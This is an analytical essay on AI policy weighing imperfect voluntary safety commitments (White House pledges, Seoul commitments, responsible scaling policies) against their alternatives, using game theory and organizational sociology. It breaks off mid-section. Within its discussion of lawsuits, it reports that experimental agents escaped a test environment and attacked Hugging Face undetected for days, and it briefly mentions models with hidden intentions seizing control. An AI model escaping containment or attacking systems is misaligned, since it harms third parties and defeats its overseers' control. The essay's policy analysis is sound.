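# Are imperfect voluntary norms better than none in AI safety?

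## What voluntary AI safety norms are, and what "none" means

Voluntary norms in AI safety are publicly stated standards of conduct that AI companies adopt with no legal duty to do so and no legal penalty written into them. Typically, a company promises to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, or publish the test results. Some binding rules exist, such as the European Union's AI Act, but much of AI policy worldwide still depends on such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from the United States, Canada, the G7 group of large economies and an international summit in Seoul.

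People who follow AI policy disagree about what such promises are worth. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called the first White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a 2024 newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was more critical of the promises that followed. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he saw "tremendous self-policing" in the industry, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

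### Norm, law, contract and custom

A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. With a voluntary norm, a company may decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't check. Wang and colleagues name all of these as known weaknesses and add that voluntary measures often lack monitoring.

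Signing a contract is voluntary too, but a signed contract gives the other party a claim in court. The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 gave nobody such a claim, and their text has no clause on breach.

A voluntary norm carries no penalty of its own, but other laws may penalize a company that breaks its promise. A reader who commented on the Center for AI Safety newsletter pointed out that a company that advertises a product by its safety practices and then drops them may be liable for deceptive advertising, and that a listed company may be liable for misleading its shareholders. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its existing powers to open an investigation of several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation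 does not mean that the FTC will treat a missed safety promise as deception.

Voluntary norms also differ from unstated customs in that they are published, which gives outsiders something to hold a company to. A company that tests its models thoroughly out of habit or professional pride may stop without outsiders noticing. By this measure, some voluntary schemes are not voluntary norms. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers choose to participate, Newsday reported. Three months later the government had not published the framework behind the order, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. The public cannot tell whether companies are complying with a scheme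 that is confidential.

### Pledges and safety frameworks

Voluntary norms in AI come in two main forms. In a government-brokered pledge, officials negotiate one text and several companies sign it. A safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) treats capability thresholds as central to these policies. The company defines a level of ability it considers high-risk, and a model that reaches that level triggers specific assessments and protections. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and early debates used "RSPs" for every company's framework.

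The main instruments, in order of date, are these:

- July 2023: seven companies agree to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies join in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first RSP.
- May 2024: sixteen organizations agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. By February 2025 others had joined, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
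- November 2025: at least twelve companies have safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year, by the count of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.
- September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, as set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

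The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the 2023 commitments in full. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Four further commitments dealt with public trust: marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, researching societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and building systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments differ greatly in how firmly they bind. A company that did no red-teaming would plainly be in breach, but it is hard to think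 of conduct that would breach a promise to help with society's greatest challenges.

The scope was also narrow. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading systems at the time. A company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing models without any of them being covered. Wang and colleagues note that when the second group signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

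A larger gap concerned what should happen after a test. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would inform the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let the public download its weights. The preamble does include a duty to make sure that products are safe before releasing them to the public. But a company that tested a model, found a serious danger, reported it and released the model anyway would have kept each of the specific promises on testing and reporting. The commitments also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as an AP report in Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement.

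The Seoul commitments partly tied test results to decisions about developing and deploying models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain what the company would do if a model reached them. If no protection could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France as well as the large American developers.

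Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether a model has crossed them. Companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They can also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. The commitments are therefore a pledge to write a framework, and most of the substance is in the frameworks themselves, which each company can rewrite without consulting the others.

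### The parts of an if-then commitment

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific protections in place if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. A complete commitment needs a description of the capability, a test that would reveal it, a list of protections, a rule for what happens if the protections aren't ready, and a way for outsiders to check whether the company kept its promise.

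Biological weapons provide the clearest case so far. Before releasing a model, a company tests whether it could give someone substantial help in making such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ran such tests on new models and could not rule out that the models might help. In response, all three reported stronger security, tighter controls on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring of that use, though none had shown that its model could help build a weapon. How a framework treats this uncertainty makes a large difference in practice, because a company that waits for proof of danger may not act until after the harm.

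The pause commitment is the part of an if-then commitment that requires developers to stop work until the necessary protections exist. In the biological case, it would have required a developer without adequate safeguards to hold back its model. All three developers reported that they had safeguards to add, so the episode is evidence that companies will sometimes add protections when a test goes badly, but not evidence about whether they would pause. Pausing is also far more expensive than adding a filter.

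*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies. It found conditions for halting development and deployment, along with plans to test models before release, during training and afterwards. On accountability, the companies expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, so outside verification, meaning a check on compliance by a party that the company does not control, was still a possibility rather than a commitment at that stage.

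### Better than which alternative?

Someone who calls an imperfect norm "better than none" is comparing the actual world with an alternative, the baseline. People who argue about voluntary norms use at least three baselines, often without saying which, and some of their disagreement disappears once they distinguish them.

The no-norm baseline is a world with the same companies, laws and competition, but without the promise. Wang and colleagues have this comparison in mind when they recommend disclosures that would clarify whether the commitments changed what companies did. Whether a promise changed a company's behavior is a separate question from whether the company kept it. If a company promises five safety tests and runs all five, but would have run them anyway, it has complied fully and the promise has had no effect. If a rival would have run one test without a promise, but promises five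 and runs three, the promise has produced two extra tests even though the rival broke it.

There is good reason to suspect that some AI commitments resemble the first company's. The 2023 text describes red-teaming as essential for building successful products and model weights as core intellectual property, which a company has reason to protect even without a pledge. AP noted that companies were already taking some of the measures in the 2026 accord in some form, or had promised them before. But self-interest doesn't guarantee that a company will do enough testing or protect its models well enough, and a public promise could lead it to do more. To find out whether a promise had that effect, a researcher would need to know what the company had planned beforehand, which is rarely public.

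The law baseline is a world in which the same political attention went into binding rules. Under this baseline, the downsides of a voluntary norm include whatever officials, advocates and journalists could otherwise have achieved with the time they spent on it. The Center for AI Safety argued along these lines after the Seoul summit. It granted that RSPs were useful as one layer of defense, but argued that companies could violate them without serious repercussions, that campaigning for them had become less productive since 2023, and that they did not deserve most of the AI safety movement's political energy.

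The fair comparison for a voluntary norm is an attempt to pass a law, which may fail. Suppose a year of campaigning can either secure a pledge or raise the chance of a law by five percentage points. If the law would do thirty times as much good as the pledge, campaigning for the law has 1.5 times the expected benefit (0.05 × 30). If the law would do only ten times as much good, campaigning for it has half the expected benefit, and the pledge is the better goal. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but the example shows why two people who both prefer a good law to a good pledge can disagree about where to put their effort.

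The pledge may also make a law more or less likely. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien thought it was still unclear whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. Binding rules can also be fragile. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed mandatory requirements, but nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

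The withdrawal baseline is a world in which a norm existed, but then a company abandoned it or the public stopped believing in it. This differs from a world that never had the norm. The reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety argued that large organizations create new teams and procedures easily but find it much harder to change them, which suggests that some good practices might outlast the promise that produced them. The same reader thought that a company that drops a commitment looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees. If so, people will trust its next promise less than its first, and perhaps other companies' promises too. A norm can also lose its force while its text stays the same. The reader complained that when critics tell companies that a step they took meant nothing, the companies have less reason to take another.

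This baseline matters for two decisions. Someone deciding whether to defend a flawed existing framework should compare keeping it with losing it. Someone deciding whether to ask for a new one should allow for the chance that it will later collapse. Frameworks are especially vulnerable to collapse because the company that wrote one can revise it alone, as Anthropic did with the RSP in 2026.

The same norm can be better than one baseline and worse than another. A pledge to publish safety test results is better than the no-norm baseline if companies publish results they would otherwise have kept secret. It is worse than the law baseline if legislators, satisfied with the pledge, drop a bill that would have required the same reports and let a regulator check them. If the companies later stop publishing, people who relied on the reports may be worse off than if they had built their own sources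 of information from the start.

"Better" also needs defining, since it may refer to what companies do, what the public knows, or the laws that come later. One of these can improve without the others. A company may tighten the security of its model weights but, for sound security reasons, tell nobody how, so the public learns nothing. Another may publish a candid report on a risky model that it was always going to release, which informs the public but doesn't change the company's conduct. A pledge that companies openly ignore does little for conduct, but its failure may persuade a legislator that only a statute will work.

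## How an unenforced promise can coordinate rival companies

Defenders of voluntary norms argue that some companies race mainly because they expect their rivals to, and that a public promise can change that expectation even if nobody enforces it. Whether this works depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. A small game with made-up numbers shows the exact condition.

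### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to hold back, for example by delaying a new model until its protections are ready, or to race ahead. Each company scores the outcome in points that cover everything it cares about, from revenue to the chance of a disaster. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A company that holds back alone gets 0, because it loses customers and staff to its rival and still faces the danger its rival creates. A company that races alone could get 3 or 5, and the two values lead to very different games.

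| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 in an assurance game, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Suppose a company gets 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. Its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so holding back is the better choice when p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each company is willing to hold back if it is sure enough that the other will too.

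A company that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will show restraint expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would do better if both held back. If the rival's public promise raises that chance to 70 percent, the expected payoffs become 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so the company restrains itself without any action by a regulator. Once both companies expect restraint, neither has a reason to break its promise, since racing alone would bring 3 instead of 4.

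However, the promise has to be believable, and on this point the game offers less support to defenders of voluntary norms. A company that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore sign the same pledge as an honest company, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what a company will do. Better evidence comes from steps that cost money and make sense only for a company that means to keep its word, such as hiring a security team or letting outsiders inspect its tests.

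Assurance is also harder to get when there are more rivals. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. Restraint might fail if even one of a signatory's five rivals raced ahead. In that case, if the five decided independently, the signatory would have to think each was about 92 percent likely to hold back to be two-thirds sure that all of them would.

Now suppose that a company racing alone gets 5. The expected payoff from racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint is better only if p is above 2, which is impossible. A company does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint, since 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. A promise that only changes what the companies expect of each other therefore gives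 neither a reason to show restraint.

A promise can still work if there is a penalty for breaking it. Let k be the number of points a company loses by racing after it has promised to restrain, and let p be the probability it assigns to its rival restraining. Racing now earns 2 + 3p − k points, so restraint is the better choice when p is above 2 − k. If k is 1.5, the company must think its rival is more than 50 percent likely to restrain. If k is 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, whatever the company expects its rival to do. If k is above 2, restraint is better even if the rival is certain to race. A fairly small change in the penalty can therefore determine whether the promise has any effect.

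### Why an arbitrary standard can help

Companies that want to restrain themselves still have to agree on what restraint means. They might disagree about whether to test models before each release or each time the computing power used in training has grown fourfold. They might also disagree about whether a model is dangerous if it helps a novice make a weapon, or only if it helps an expert. If each company follows its own standard, it cannot easily tell whether a rival is racing or just has a different view of caution.

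The economist Thomas Schelling described a way out of such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The station's only special merit as a meeting place is that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

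A published safety standard can serve as a focal point even if its content is partly arbitrary. Suppose one company would like to require extra protections once a model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, its rival prefers 80, and a pledge they have both signed sets the line at 75. Neither company thinks 75 is correct, but each can now predict what the other will do when a model reaches it, and can object if the other does nothing. Drivers get the same benefit from a rule about which side of the road to use. This is the main reason defenders are willing to accept a flawed standard, since companies can correct the number later but may never start coordinating without one.

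A focal point makes companies' behavior predictable, but that behavior can still be bad. Once companies have built their procedures around a weak standard, raising it takes a second round of coordination, and a company that moves first pays for protections that its rivals lack.

A standard also has to be precise enough for companies to see whether others are following it, and the 2026 Accord mostly isn't. Its signatories state that they "believe" each company "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who had negotiated security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, objected that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show them to be false. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*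 reported a similar complaint by Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, that the text doesn't define terms such as "robust internal controls". The Accord does contain one firm promise, that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord itself is too vague to be a focal point, but those meetings could produce one.

### What a broken promise costs without a regulator

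In a prisoner's dilemma, the defenders' argument works only if something supplies k. The defenders say that a company's reputation, its employees and two bodies of existing law can do so.

Reputation is the easiest of these to invoke. During the Paris AI summit of early 2025, Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company that makes a commitment knows the government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can lead to public outrage and government action. He added that this depends on people paying attention, and that a company may otherwise face no repercussions.

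Wildeford uses Google as his example. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a move back toward national security work, and employees who protested lost their jobs. In early 2025 Google formally dropped the promise, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. Wildeford allowed that the change may have had merit. The case is still discouraging for the argument about k, because the public and staff pressure that led Google to make the promise was too weak to hold the company to it seven years later.

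Employees can put pressure on a company in ways customers cannot, because a small number of researchers are hard to replace and know what happens inside it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and aired his concerns on X, and a wave of public warnings about AI followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay on the need to slow the development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside testers placed permanently inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him and committed his company to having them. This sequence, reported by Nautilus, is consistent with employees having influence, but it doesn't establish that Coxon's resignation moved either executive. The episode also arose from alarm about the technology in general rather than the breach of a particular promise.

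Negligence law could add a financial cost to falling below a voluntary standard, even for a company that never signed it. Someone injured by a product can sue its maker for failing to take reasonable care. To decide what care was reasonable, courts often look at what similar companies do, Wildeford explained, drawing on a study of tort law and AI by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. If most AI companies adopt a safety practice to deal with a known risk, and experts in the field endorse it, a claimant can argue that a company that skipped the practice was careless.

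Industry practice can also protect a careless company if it shows that everyone else was equally careless. American courts limit this defense by treating custom as evidence that they may reject. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. A more serious weakness is that a negligence claim requires an injury, so a company that breaks its promise and releases a risky model owes nothing if no harm results. Damages after a catastrophe would come too late to matter.

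Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in California in early November 2025 accused OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death, among other things, over ChatGPT's conversations with people who were suicidal or delusional, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Oregon sued the company a year later, and its claims also include negligence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). These cases are about harm to ChatGPT users, and no plaintiff is reported to have asked a court to treat the industry's safety frameworks as the measure of reasonable care. The link between voluntary norms and negligence is therefore still a legal theory.

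Deception law is more directly relevant to promises because it addresses misleading statements themselves. The FTC's investigation of AI companies can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC asked for marketing materials and documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) noted that the agency had taken no formal action against either company by early November.

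US states have gone further and filed suits. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI separately, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and sought civil penalties and orders against further misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about whether it had tested the product adequately, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Texas has brought a similar case under its own deceptive trade practices law, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Oregon's suit of November 17 also relies on consumer law and seeks at least $2.035 billion, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI has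 replied that it keeps adding safeguards, such as parental controls, and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, not one company.

These suits mostly concern a consumer product and its effect on young people. California's suit, filed on November 16, is much more relevant to voluntary safety norms. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, which shows one way staff can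 increase the legal risk of breaking a promise.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

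The size of k in such a case would depend on what the court orders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. At that rate, penalties would reach $1 billion only after 400,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change how the company works. Those remedies could matter more than the fines, since taking away the profits of racing directly lowers the 5 in the game.

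Deception law is of limited use for coordination. It punishes a company that secretly breaks a safety promise, but a company that announces it is withdrawing one, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment in 2026, has not deceived anyone about what it will do next. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. It is much safer for a company to say that it believes in monitoring than to say that it monitors all its tests, which can turn out to be false. As courts take safety promises more seriously, company lawyers will write them more carefully, and some future promises may be too vague to coordinate anyone.

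### Agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about the risk

The game assumes that both companies see the same payoffs. But people in AI disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary sees little benefit in restraint. In autumn 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first RSP, Holden Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger each argued that conditional promises could get around this disagreement.

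Both had ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Hubinger was a research scientist there who had helped draft the RSP, and he disclosed this when making his argument. Their interests are a reason to examine their claims closely, though readers can check the reasoning without trusting either of them.

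Karnofsky described RSPs as a good compromise between people with different views of AI. Some thought the risks he worried about were far off or ridiculous. Others thought the risks were real but expected safety research to keep up, helped by more capable models. A third group took the risks seriously but put more weight on staying ahead of rival countries. None of these people would support an immediate halt, but all could accept a rule that developers must test for specific dangers and stop if they find one they have no protections against.

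Suppose a company would lose 100 points by pausing. A skeptical executive who gives the tests a 2 percent chance of revealing the danger expects to lose 2 points by promising to pause if they do, compared with a certain 100 by pausing immediately. A worried executive who puts the chance at 60 percent thinks the promise will probably lead to a pause. Both can sign the promise while disagreeing about AI as much as before.

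Karnofsky thought that regulation would be necessary even with RSPs, and that it should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He criticized people who opposed a conditional pause because others might mistake it for enough. He thought they should not fight it if it was better than the status quo.

Critics questioned whether compromise was a virtue in this case. One argued that if a technology has a substantial chance of killing everyone, a position between building it and not building it isn't reasonable just because it is in the middle. Others objected to the burden of proof. A typical if-then commitment lets a company continue until a test shows danger, but these critics wanted the company to stop until it could show safety. A defender answered that a company that has to test its models already carries part of the burden, and that a good framework would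 require a convincing safety argument before each risky step. The value of the rule then depends on the quality of the tests, and in 2023 nobody knew how to write a test that would prove a very capable model safe.

Hubinger told people who wanted a pause that they presumably had some condition in mind that would end it, so they should ask companies to write that condition into their frameworks. In his plan, companies would first commit to stop scaling up their models when a test shows a certain dangerous ability, and to resume only when they meet specific safety and security targets. While models are still weak, companies would only need to test whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, which he thought testers could establish reliably. For models that might be able to seize control from people, companies would need to understand the model's internal workings well enough to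 rule out hidden intentions. Until that science was ready, they could not scale further and would have to move resources into it. Governments would make such rules binding along the way. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not necessarily what he expected by default, and he worried that any step could fail.

He gave several reasons why companies would agree to this when they would not agree to a general pause. "Adopt this policy" is a specific request, while the demand for a pause had no clear policy behind it at the time. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. People who doubt that current methods will ever produce dangerous systems can also sign, because if they are right the conditions will never come into force. Even people who want a permanent stop could use such a policy,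 by pressing for thresholds that are nearly impossible to meet.

These promises are easy to sign and hard to keep for the same reason, which is that the loss comes only if a test reveals danger. The skeptical executive signed because the expected loss was 2 points. Once a test reveals the danger, the loss is 100 points, and the executive has to decide again, under competition, whether to accept it. Agreeing in advance helps somewhat, since the company now has to break a public promise to continue, but whether it keeps the promise depends on k at that moment. A supporter of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause made this objection to Hubinger. He argued that a company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same pressure that drives the race now, both to avoid pausing and to end any pause quickly.

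People also disagreed about whether Anthropic's first RSP contained a real pause commitment. A critic pointed out that its conditions for further training were largely security measures that Anthropic could carry out whenever it liked, so he could not imagine the company wanting to continue and being unable to. Hubinger replied that if a model reached the next level of danger before the security work was finished, Anthropic had committed to stop until that work was done. He conceded that this was a fairly weak pause commitment. It usefully gave the company a deadline for its security work, but it would not have tested whether a company would stop when it had no way to make its model safe.

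### If frontier AI is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who accept all of this still think voluntary restraint will fail, because they believe racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3. Wildeford shares the worry. Companies that ignore safety while others maintain it can move faster, spend less and gain market share or a technological lead, which pressures the others to do the same. He concluded that voluntary commitments are valuable in the interim but probably have to become binding.

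Dasdan's preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), is more pessimistic. He lists five conditions that together make a coordination failure hard to escape: there are several independent actors, each one's choice harms the others, racing is each actor's best option whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all held back, and enforcement is difficult. He argues that AI development meets all five. He also argues that coordination is harder for AI than for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where it partly succeeded, in part because AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify.

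The third condition matters most, and whether it holds depends on what companies have promised. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons costs little and loses few customers, so a company gains little by being the only one without it, and the payoff from racing alone may well be 3 or less. A company that pauses for several months could lose its place among the leaders, so the payoff from racing alone may be 5 or far more. The same industry can therefore be in an assurance game over safeguards and a prisoner's dilemma over pauses. The three developers that added protections against biological misuse in 2025 fit the assurance game.

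Repetition could sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the two companies expect to meet again, each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races first. A company that races then gets 5 points now and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps showing restraint gets 4 each round. Restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3, which is an easy condition to meet. But if a single round of racing would win a lead worth 20 points, the required chance rises to (20 − 4)/(20 − 2), or about 89 percent. A company that believes the next model could decide the whole contest therefore has little reason to fear later retaliation.

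Retaliation also requires that companies can see what their rivals do. Dasdan points out that the standard results on repeated games assume patient players, no fixed end and perfectly observable actions, and he argues that AI development lacks these conditions. The Hugging Face attack supports his point about observation. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If a company can miss such an event on its own computers, its competitors are unlikely to notice it in time.

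Defenders answer the objection by making promises conditional on what rivals do. A matching clause commits a company to restrain itself as long as its rivals do. An escape clause releases it from a promise in stated circumstances, such as when a competitor is about to overtake it with a model that lacks safeguards. Anthropic's first RSP allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Altman's response to Amodei in September 2026 was a simpler matching promise, in which one company took on a commitment because a rival had done so.

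A matching clause helps by shortening the time during which the careful company loses. In the prisoner's dilemma without the cost k, if each company discovers halfway through a round that its rival is racing and then races too, a company that starts out restraining alone gets 0 for half the round and 2 for the other half, an average of 1. The racer gets 5 for half and 2 for half, an average of 3.5. Restraint is then the better choice when p is above 2/3, just as in the assurance game. If discovery comes a quarter of the way through the round, the required probability drops to about 29 percent. If it takes more than two-thirds of the round, no probability is high enough. The clause therefore depends on quick detection, which is the strongest practical argument for embedded evaluators and other outside verification, as long as their findings reach the rival companies quickly.

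Escape clauses make a promise less credible. In the version of the game where companies choose without seeing each other's choice and the penalty k is 1.5, a company bound by an unconditional promise restrained once it thought its rival was 50 percent likely to do so. If an escape clause excuses a company from the penalty whenever its rival has raced, the company needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will restrain before it does so itself. The threshold rises because the clause removes the penalty when the rival races, which is what a nervous company expects.

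An escape clause also raises the question of who decides that the emergency has come. A company under pressure will be inclined to see its rivals as reckless, and outsiders may not be able to check whether it is right. If the public accepts a false excuse one time in three, a k of 1.5 falls to an expected 1, and the promise no longer changes anything. The choice of trigger matters just as much, because if a clause refers to any developer anywhere, a single company outside all the pledges can release everyone else from theirs.

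Few people would believe that a company will let itself fall hopelessly behind an unsafe competitor to keep a voluntary promise. A promise with a narrow exit clause is therefore more believable than one with no exit, provided that using the clause is slow and embarrassing. OpenAI's version moves in this direction by requiring the company to confirm that the risks have really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. A stricter version would require an outside body to confirm that its conditions had been met, and would restore the original promise once the rival had put its safeguards in place.

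## How organizations come to follow standards they adopted for show

In a game between two companies, each is a single decision-maker that either keeps its promise or breaks it. But real companies employ hundreds or thousands of people who want different things, and defenders of voluntary norms base a second argument on this. Leaders who make a promise only to look responsible may have to hire people who take it seriously, and those people may get the company to keep it. This argument comes from the sociology of organizations, where it developed partly as a reply to a more pessimistic idea.

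### Why organizations adopt policies they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why modern organizations have so many departments, plans and written rules. Most theorists assumed that these exist because they coordinate work efficiently. But researchers who studied organizations from the inside kept finding broken rules, decisions nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control much.

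Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many structures because society regards them as proper. A firm with a research department looks modern and well run, which helps it win support whether or not the department discovers anything. Approved procedures also help an organization defend itself against claims of negligence.

Following proper procedures strictly can also slow an organization's work and cost it money, but dropping them would hurt its reputation. Many organizations therefore keep the policy to show outsiders, let their staff work as before, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. An AI company would be decoupled if its framework required a safety review before every release, but managers always scheduled the review for the afternoon before launch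 and reviewers always signed the form without delaying the model.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations in the same field become so similar and identified three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and carry them from one employer to the next.

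AI companies face all of these pressures. Governments asked them for commitments in Washington and Seoul, and safety researchers who change jobs take their expectations with them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original RSP's publication, and it credits its own example. Copying is plausible, since nobody in 2023 knew what a good framework looked like. But governments were pressing for safety commitments in the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the cause was imitation or coercion.

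These pressures explain why companies adopt policies, and they would produce a dozen similar frameworks even if none worked. The number of companies with a framework is therefore weak evidence about safety.

### How an empty policy can become real

Suppose an AI company publishes a safety framework mainly to reassure politicians, and its leaders don't intend to delay any product because of it. The company promises test reports in the framework, so it creates a small team to write them. Most people who apply for such jobs worry about dangerous models, so the leaders, who adopted the framework for show, have now hired people who believe in it to run it.

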